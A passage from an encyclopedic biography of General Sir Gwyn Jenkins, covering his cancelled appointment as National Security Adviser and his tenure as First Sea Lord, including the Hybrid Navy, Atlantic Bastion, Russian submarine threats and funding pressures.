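That November he also became Commandant General Royal Marines, the professional head of his corps. He took over from Sir Rob Magowan at a ceremony at the Commando Training Centre in Lympstone, Devon. The Royal Navy was then developing the Commando Force, a plan to keep Royal Marines deployed near possible trouble spots, and had sent an amphibious group to the Mediterranean that autumn. Jenkins said the corps was "more closely integrated into the Royal Navy than ever before". Holding both jobs gave the marines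 a leader with influence in the ministry, but his other job was already demanding and full-time.

### The cancelled National Security Adviser appointment

In April 2024 Sunak chose Jenkins as the next National Security Adviser, to lead the organisation where he had once been a deputy. Sunak praised his "distinguished career" in the military and in government (Ward, 2024, *Keir Starmer cancels appointment of top Royal Marines General Gwyn Jenkins*). Jenkins was due to replace Sir Tim Barrow that summer.

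Labour won the general election in July, before Jenkins could start. In late August The Guardian reported that the new prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, had cancelled the appointment and would run the selection again. Jenkins was free to reapply. In November Starmer gave the job to Jonathan Powell, who had been Tony Blair's chief of staff throughout Blair's ten years as prime minister (Markson, 2024, *Starmer appoints Jonathan Powell as national security adviser*).

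The government's public explanation was procedural. A spokesperson said the government would consider all senior appointments "in the usual way" (ITV News, *Keir Starmer cancels appointment of top general as national security adviser*, 2024). Starmer promised an "open and transparent process" but declined to discuss individual appointments (Dunton, *PM 'halts appointment' of next national security adviser*, 2024). Neither statement explained why a selection that Sunak had already completed needed to be repeated.

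The press offered three explanations:

- **Starmer wanted an ally.** The Guardian suggested this at the time. Powell's appointment fits, since he had long experience at the top of a Labour government.
- **The Afghanistan inquiry made Jenkins a difficult choice.** Arab News' *UK PM blocks general from national security role* made this connection. Richard Hermer, the new government's chief legal adviser, had represented Afghan families at the inquiry and criticised Jenkins's failure to alert the military police, referring to him by a cipher.
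- **The data breach was the reason.** The Daily Telegraph reported this in July 2025, and also said that Downing Street had blocked news reports about his connection to the leak.

The Telegraph's account is hard to test. In August 2024 the super-injunction was still in force, so the government could not have mentioned the breach publicly even if it had been the reason. But the same government gave Jenkins another senior job almost immediately and later promoted him. Ministers may have thought the breach, or the inquiry, mattered more for a post working closely with the prime minister, but neither can have ruled him out of high office. The government has not confirmed any of the three explanations.

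### Germany and Norway

Jenkins returned to the Ministry of Defence in August 2024 as strategic adviser to the Defence Secretary, John Healey. In January 2025 Bancroft described him as working on "big multinational projects" without an official title, although his official biography lists the adviser title from August 2024.

The biography credits him with negotiating Britain's defence agreement with Germany, the Trinity House Agreement, which the two governments signed in October 2024. He also coordinated work on a strategic partnership with Norway. He received a knighthood in the 2025 New Year Honours and was still working for Healey that May, when the government chose him to lead the Navy.

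## First Sea Lord since May 2025

Admiral Sir Ben Key, First Sea Lord since November 2021, left the post early. In the first week of May 2025, the Royal Navy postponed its annual Sea Power Conference and told delegates that Key had stepped back from all duties "for private reasons", according to *Sea Power Conference 2025* (2025), a notice from the organiser, the Council on Geostrategy. Forces News reported that month that the Ministry of Defence had confirmed an investigation into misconduct allegations against him. Vice Admiral Sir Martin Connell, the Navy's second most senior officer, took command for the next three weeks.

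John Healey, then Defence Secretary, announced Jenkins's appointment on 15 May, days after the BBC's reports about his time in special forces. Jenkins took over from Connell on 27 May in the Great Cabin of Nelson's flagship, HMS Victory, at Portsmouth. He also remained Commandant General Royal Marines, according to the Royal Navy's *New First Sea Lord officially takes up role* (2025).

### A Royal Marine at the head of the Navy

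The list of past holders supports the press claim that Jenkins is the first non-sailor in the job "in centuries". Everyone listed before him has a naval rank except Lord Harry Powlett, a politician who held the post from 1738 to 1742. Powlett might count as a sailor because he started out in the Navy, but he also served in Portugal in 1710 as an aide to the Earl of Galway, an army commander, and sat in the House of Commons for almost 40 years. Either way, every holder listed in the more than 280 years between Powlett and Jenkins had a naval rank.

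Healey called the appointment a "hugely significant moment". Radakin, a former First Sea Lord, said it reflected how closely the corps was now tied to the rest of the Navy. Lord Sarfraz argued in PoliticsHome that modern wars no longer divide neatly into land, sea and air, and that merit should count for more than custom. He also listed problems Jenkins was inheriting, including late and over-budget shipbuilding, maintenance gaps in the carrier fleet and misconduct cases.

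The obvious doubt about having a Royal Marine as First Sea Lord is experience, since Jenkins's official biography includes no command of a ship or submarine and his success depends on getting more of both to sea. A sympathetic Forces News opinion piece on his first speech raised a concern unrelated to his being a Marine. Jenkins wanted new tools for assessing leaders within 100 days, and the piece expressed concern that they would reward one standard type of leader when different circumstances call for different styles.

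### The programme in his speeches

Jenkins gave his first speech in the job on 10 September 2025 at DSEI, a London arms fair. In *First Sea Lord General Sir Gwyn Jenkins Speech at DSEI 2025* (2025), he said his mission over the next four years was to make the Navy ready for war. His priorities were the nuclear deterrent, innovation, leadership and agility. He said that 35 years of treating peace as permanent had left Britain with a smaller fleet and "inevitable readiness challenges", and that the Navy was keeping its Type 23 frigates in service for twice as long as planned.

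Jenkins also set himself deadlines, some of which have since changed. Molinelli (2025), in *UK: First Sea Lord sets out an ambitious 4-year plan*, noted that Jenkins was publicly naming targets and inviting people to hold him to them.

| Aim | Date given in September 2025 | Latest date given |
|---|---|---|
| Navy ready for war | 2029 | 2029 |
| First jet-powered drone launched from a carrier | 2026 | 2027 |
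| First uncrewed escort sailing with a warship | By September 2027 | By April 2028, if his April 2026 wording is exact |
| First Atlantic Bastion sensors in the water | 2026 | 2026 |

The carrier launch has slipped by a year. It is less clear whether the escort has also slipped. Jenkins promised it "within the next two years" in September 2025 and used the same words seven months later, so he may have moved the date or simply reused the phrase.

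On 8 December 2025 Jenkins launched the Warfighting Ready Plan 2029, which the Navy had based on wargames of its strengths and weaknesses. Jenkins (2025), in *First Sea Lord's speech delivered to the International Sea Power Conference 2025*, said the plan also covered officer training and bureaucracy. He claimed that the Navy's cuts to unnecessary process over the previous 100 days would save its people 200,000 hours within a year. That averages less than seven hours each across more than 30,000 people.

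In February 2026 Jenkins told a conference of naval leaders that they could no longer use a shortage of resources as an excuse. "We fight with what we've got," he said, according to the Royal Navy (2026). He also began to organise the navies of northern Europe against Russia's Northern Fleet. Britain already led the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten countries that respond together to crises in the Baltic, the North Atlantic and the waters in and around the Arctic. He wanted their navies to train together and share equipment, stockpiles and war plans, so that they could act while NATO was still deciding.

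He had promised a formal declaration by the end of 2026, and he met that deadline in Oslo on 10 November. The Ministry of Defence's *New Royal Navy-Led Northern Navies Initiative* (2026) announced the agreement. The ten countries still have the harder task of buying compatible equipment and making common plans.

#### Oslo, November 2026

Jenkins signed the agreement during the Sea Power Conference, which the Navy held that year aboard the carrier HMS Prince of Wales. In his speech there he described "the most extensive recapitalisation of the Royal Navy since the Second World War". Allison (2026), in *Royal Navy in biggest rebuild since Second World War*, reported his list:

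- 13 frigates in build, made up of eight Type 26s and five Type 31s
- six Common Combat Vessels, ships meant to command uncrewed systems
- four Dreadnought submarines, which will carry the nuclear deterrent
- the last of the Astute attack submarines, and up to a dozen successors under AUKUS, the pact with Australia and the United States
- four amphibious ships and four Fleet Solid Support ships, which carry stores and ammunition

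The current programme comes to 280,000 tonnes of new steel, and ships that are still only planned would raise that to about 450,000. The frigate, Dreadnought and Astute programmes were under way before Jenkins took office, though he can influence how quickly they enter service. The first Type 26, HMS Glasgow, should reach initial operating capability in 2028, which leaves little time before his 2029 deadline.

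Jenkins said the Defence Secretary, by then Wes Streeting, had told the Navy to be ready to fight within 1,000 days. Counted from the speech, that period ends in August 2029, matching the target Jenkins had already set. He did not present war as certain, and Forces News' *Risk of conflict may be on the rise* reported his view that Britain could still deter its enemies if they believed it was serious about defence.

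### Russia and the North Atlantic

Almost everything in the programme is based on Jenkins's view of Russia. He argues that Russia has kept investing in its Northern Fleet throughout the war in Ukraine, and that Russian submarines threaten the cables and pipelines Britain depends on, as well as the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear weapons. In December 2025 he said Britain and its allies were in danger of losing the advantage they had held in the Atlantic since 1945, and were "holding on, but not by much".

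Asked on a podcast in August 2026 what worried him most, Jenkins said that "as allies, we are struggling to contain very capable submarines" (Allison, 2026, *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs*). He was also talking about GUGI, a Russian directorate that operates deep-diving submarines and the survey ship Yantar. Moscow presents GUGI as a research body, but Jenkins said its sole purpose was to prepare to destroy underwater infrastructure, in a war or as economic pressure.

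Service chiefs have an interest in stressing threats, especially when governments are setting budgets. Jenkins's August remark is more credible than most such warnings because it also reflected badly on his own force. But it was a general judgement, and he gave no examples of submarines that the allies had failed to track.

Jenkins said at Admiralty House in September 2026 that the Navy was deploying an average of two warships a week to watch Russian vessels and the "shadow fleet", the tankers Russia uses to get around sanctions. Forces News' *'Lose the war at sea and you lose the war'* also reported his call for Britain to "rediscover what it means to be a maritime nation". A frigate following a Russian ship cannot train for other tasks or go in for repair.

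Jenkins said in December 2025 that Russian incursions into British waters had risen by 30% in two years. In November 2026, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said that Russian activity had risen by 41% in that year alone (*Defence Secretary Wes Streeting speech at Atlantic Future Forum*, 2026). The two men may have been counting different things, and the percentages do not show how large the problem is without the number of vessels.

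### The Hybrid Navy

The Hybrid Navy is Jenkins's plan to make the fleet larger and harder to destroy by adding uncrewed vessels and aircraft to its crewed ones. His rule is "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary". A Type 26 frigate hunting submarines would sail with two uncrewed escorts carrying extra sensors, weapons and decoys. Carriers would launch jet-powered drones alongside their crewed fighters, and small teams of Royal Marines would work with uncrewed boats and aircraft. Jenkins groups most of this under three programmes, which Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Details Multi-layered, All-Domain Approach to Building North Atlantic Deterrence* (2025) describes as integrated concepts. Atlantic Bastion deals with submarines, Atlantic Shield with air and missile defence, and Atlantic Strike with retaliating against an attacker.

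Much less of it is in service. Molinelli wrote in 2025 that the Navy had made its most visible progress in mine hunting, where it had been working on uncrewed systems for years before Jenkins arrived. By April 2026 the Navy had received 20 uncrewed boats from the British company Kraken for 47 Commando, a Royal Marines unit that specialises in amphibious warfare. Jenkins said in *First Sea Lord Speech at RUSI* that it had also spent several weeks turning RFA Lyme Bay, a landing ship, into a mothership for uncrewed mine hunters. Forces News reported by November that the Navy had formed a 1st Autonomous Squadron. The armed escorts, the carrier-launched jet and the Common Combat Vessels were still to come. For the jet, the Navy is working with the American company Northrop Grumman on trials of its Talon aircraft, according to Fox and Lion's *First Sea Lord announces biggest Royal Navy rebuild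 since Second World War* (2026).

Jenkins's main evidence that the larger plan will work is a wargame held at Southwick Park in late March 2026. He said the hybrid fleet had three times the missile capacity of the current one, gave commanders more choices and noticeably improved the chances of success. He was more confident at Farnborough in May, when he said the Navy knew the plan would work because it had tested it, according to Navy Leaders' *First Sea Lord Delivers Keynote at Combined Naval Event 2026* (2026).

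That claim is too strong. The Navy ran the wargame itself, with equipment it mostly does not own yet, so the result depended on what the planners assumed that equipment could do. The tripling of missile capacity is largely a count of what the planned fleet would carry. A wargame can show that such a fleet would be useful, but not that uncrewed escorts will survive a North Atlantic winter or stay in contact when an enemy jams their signals. Jenkins had said in April that the real test would come when the new systems went to sea.

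### Atlantic Bastion and Atlantic Net

Atlantic Bastion is a network for finding submarines between the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and the Norwegian Sea. Underwater sensors and uncrewed gliders would listen for them, and AI software would help distinguish them from other sounds in the sea. The network would pass that information to frigates, submarines and aircraft, which could then follow or attack the submarine. The Royal Navy (2025) also plans to connect Bastion to a "digital targeting web" so that commanders can choose and strike targets faster. Bastion's two main purposes are to guard seabed cables and pipelines and to protect the British submarine that is always on patrol with nuclear missiles. Norway, which is buying Type 26 frigates, has said it wants to connect them to the network.

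In Oslo, Jenkins described the surveillance part, Atlantic Net, as the first phase of Bastion. He said it would become operational within months, with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity as a partner. So in November 2026, Britain had warships, submarines and aircraft that could hunt submarines, as it had for decades, but the sensor network meant to connect them was not yet operational.

Jenkins said the Navy had given companies a problem to solve instead of a long list of requirements, and would issue contracts for Bastion "as a service", which normally means a company operates the equipment and the customer pays for the results. In 2025 the ministry and industry together put £14 million into testing and development, and private investment outweighed public money by four to one. Private investment lets the Navy try more ideas for less money, but £14 million was a very small start for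 a network meant to cover a large part of an ocean. Fox and Lion later reported a government commitment of £90 million for Atlantic Net.

### Autonomy, AI and human control of weapons

Jenkins talks about autonomy often and with few reservations. At Farnborough he said that drones and autonomy had "rapidly become dominant and decisive" in war, and that the Navy had no time to "pander to cynicism or traditionalists". His favourite example is the Black Sea, where he says Ukraine, without warships of its own, destroyed or disabled a third of Russia's fleet, mainly with drones, uncrewed vessels and long-range strikes. This is good evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can threaten warships close to shore, but weaker evidence that they can hunt submarines in the open Atlantic, where vessels have to travel much further and stay out longer.

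Jenkins has said that AI will let uncrewed escorts work alongside a frigate, that commercial companies are driving the technology, and that the next couple of years will be "even more amazing" than the last. In December 2025 he said he had yet to meet a commentator who gave him confidence about where AI would lead, and concluded that the Navy should organise itself to adapt quickly instead of trying to guess.

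Jenkins has said very little about human control of weapons. In his speeches at DSEI, the 2025 Sea Power Conference, RUSI and Farnborough, he did not explain who would authorise an uncrewed vessel to fire, or whether it could ever do so on its own. He came closest at RUSI, where he said that Bastion would feed data on a threat "back to us" before the Navy deployed weapons against it. This suggests that people would make the decision, at least in that system, but he did not state it as a rule.

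The gap matters because the escorts are meant to carry weapons and Jenkins stresses speed. At Farnborough he said the advantage now belongs to whoever can "sense, decide, and act faster" than an opponent, and that the Navy must spread those functions across crewed and uncrewed systems. He has also called current regulation "not fit for purpose", referring to rules for testing and certifying new technology, not rules on the use of force.

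### Ships, crews and money

Jenkins's aims look harder to reach given the state of his current fleet. *Advarer om russisk trussel i Atlanterhavet* (Nordmo, 2026), a Norwegian report from September 2026 on his warnings about Russia, described a British navy struggling with technical problems and stretched capacity. Jenkins has acknowledged problems of this kind but has given few figures. In his four speeches at DSEI, the 2025 Sea Power Conference, RUSI and Farnborough, he did not say how many frigates, destroyers or attack submarines could sail at short notice, or how many had full crews, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether availability has improved since he took over.

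A shortage of crew can limit the Navy even when its ships work. HMS Prince of Wales alone needs about 900 people, equal to nearly 3% of the Naval Service's regulars. Jenkins told industry in 2025 that the Navy worked hard to recruit and keep people but needed better ways to do it. Uncrewed vessels could help, although people still have to maintain and direct them and interpret the data they collect.

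Funding has been uncertain for much of Jenkins's tenure. In June 2026 The Maritime Executive's *Shape of Future Royal Navy Fleet Emerging* reported that arguments over inadequate funding had delayed the government's Defence Investment Plan for many months. Jenkins said in May that the delay was not holding the Navy back, because ministers had already released £115 million to start the Hybrid Navy, beginning with equipment for the Strait of Hormuz. That money could pay for an early deployment but not for a new fleet. Shephard's *UK DIP* judged in July that the Navy's transition might centre more on autonomy, AI and digital links than on building more hulls. The Defence Investment Plan included £7.1 billion over ten years for the naval base at Devonport, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy set for decade of most remarkable transformation, says Defence Secretary*. Devonport is the only British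 site that carries out deep maintenance on nuclear submarines, so the money could do more for availability than many of the drones.

The sharpest criticism concerns the Type 83, a planned air defence destroyer. In September 2025 Jenkins still described it as part of a future family of vessels. Wills (2026), in *2026 and All That*, argued that Britain had apparently abandoned it for "a still-unproven hybrid fleet". He compared the decision with defence reviews going back to 1957, in which governments gave up conventional ships in the hope that a few advanced systems could replace them. Wills mainly criticised political leadership, but his argument also casts doubt on Jenkins's assurance at RUSI that the Hybrid Navy was "not about replacing existing capabilities", because if the Type 83 has been abandoned, the hybrid fleet has replaced at least one planned capability.

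Norway's top operational commander has also urged caution, arguing that cheap drones will not replace large warships in waters where navies have to stay at sea for months and carry heavy weapons (Allison, 2026, *North Atlantic still needs big warships, says Norway admiral*). Jenkins does not propose abandoning large warships, and his favourite example centres on a Type 26. They differ more in emphasis than in substance. Jenkins wants to end the habit of building ever larger and more expensive ships, while the Norwegian commander stresses what only large ships can do.

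Jenkins has answered questions about readiness mostly by pointing to his plans. At RUSI, after the crisis in the Gulf had drawn attention to the Navy, he himself raised the questions of whether it was prepared enough, whether it could fight today, and with what. He said he would not dodge them, then turned to the Warfighting Ready Plan. In Oslo he was more direct but gave just as little detail. "Yes, we have challenges in the here and now," he said. "We all know what those are." He insisted that the Royal Navy remained a world leader and was "relentlessly focussed on improving availability and getting more of our ships to sea".
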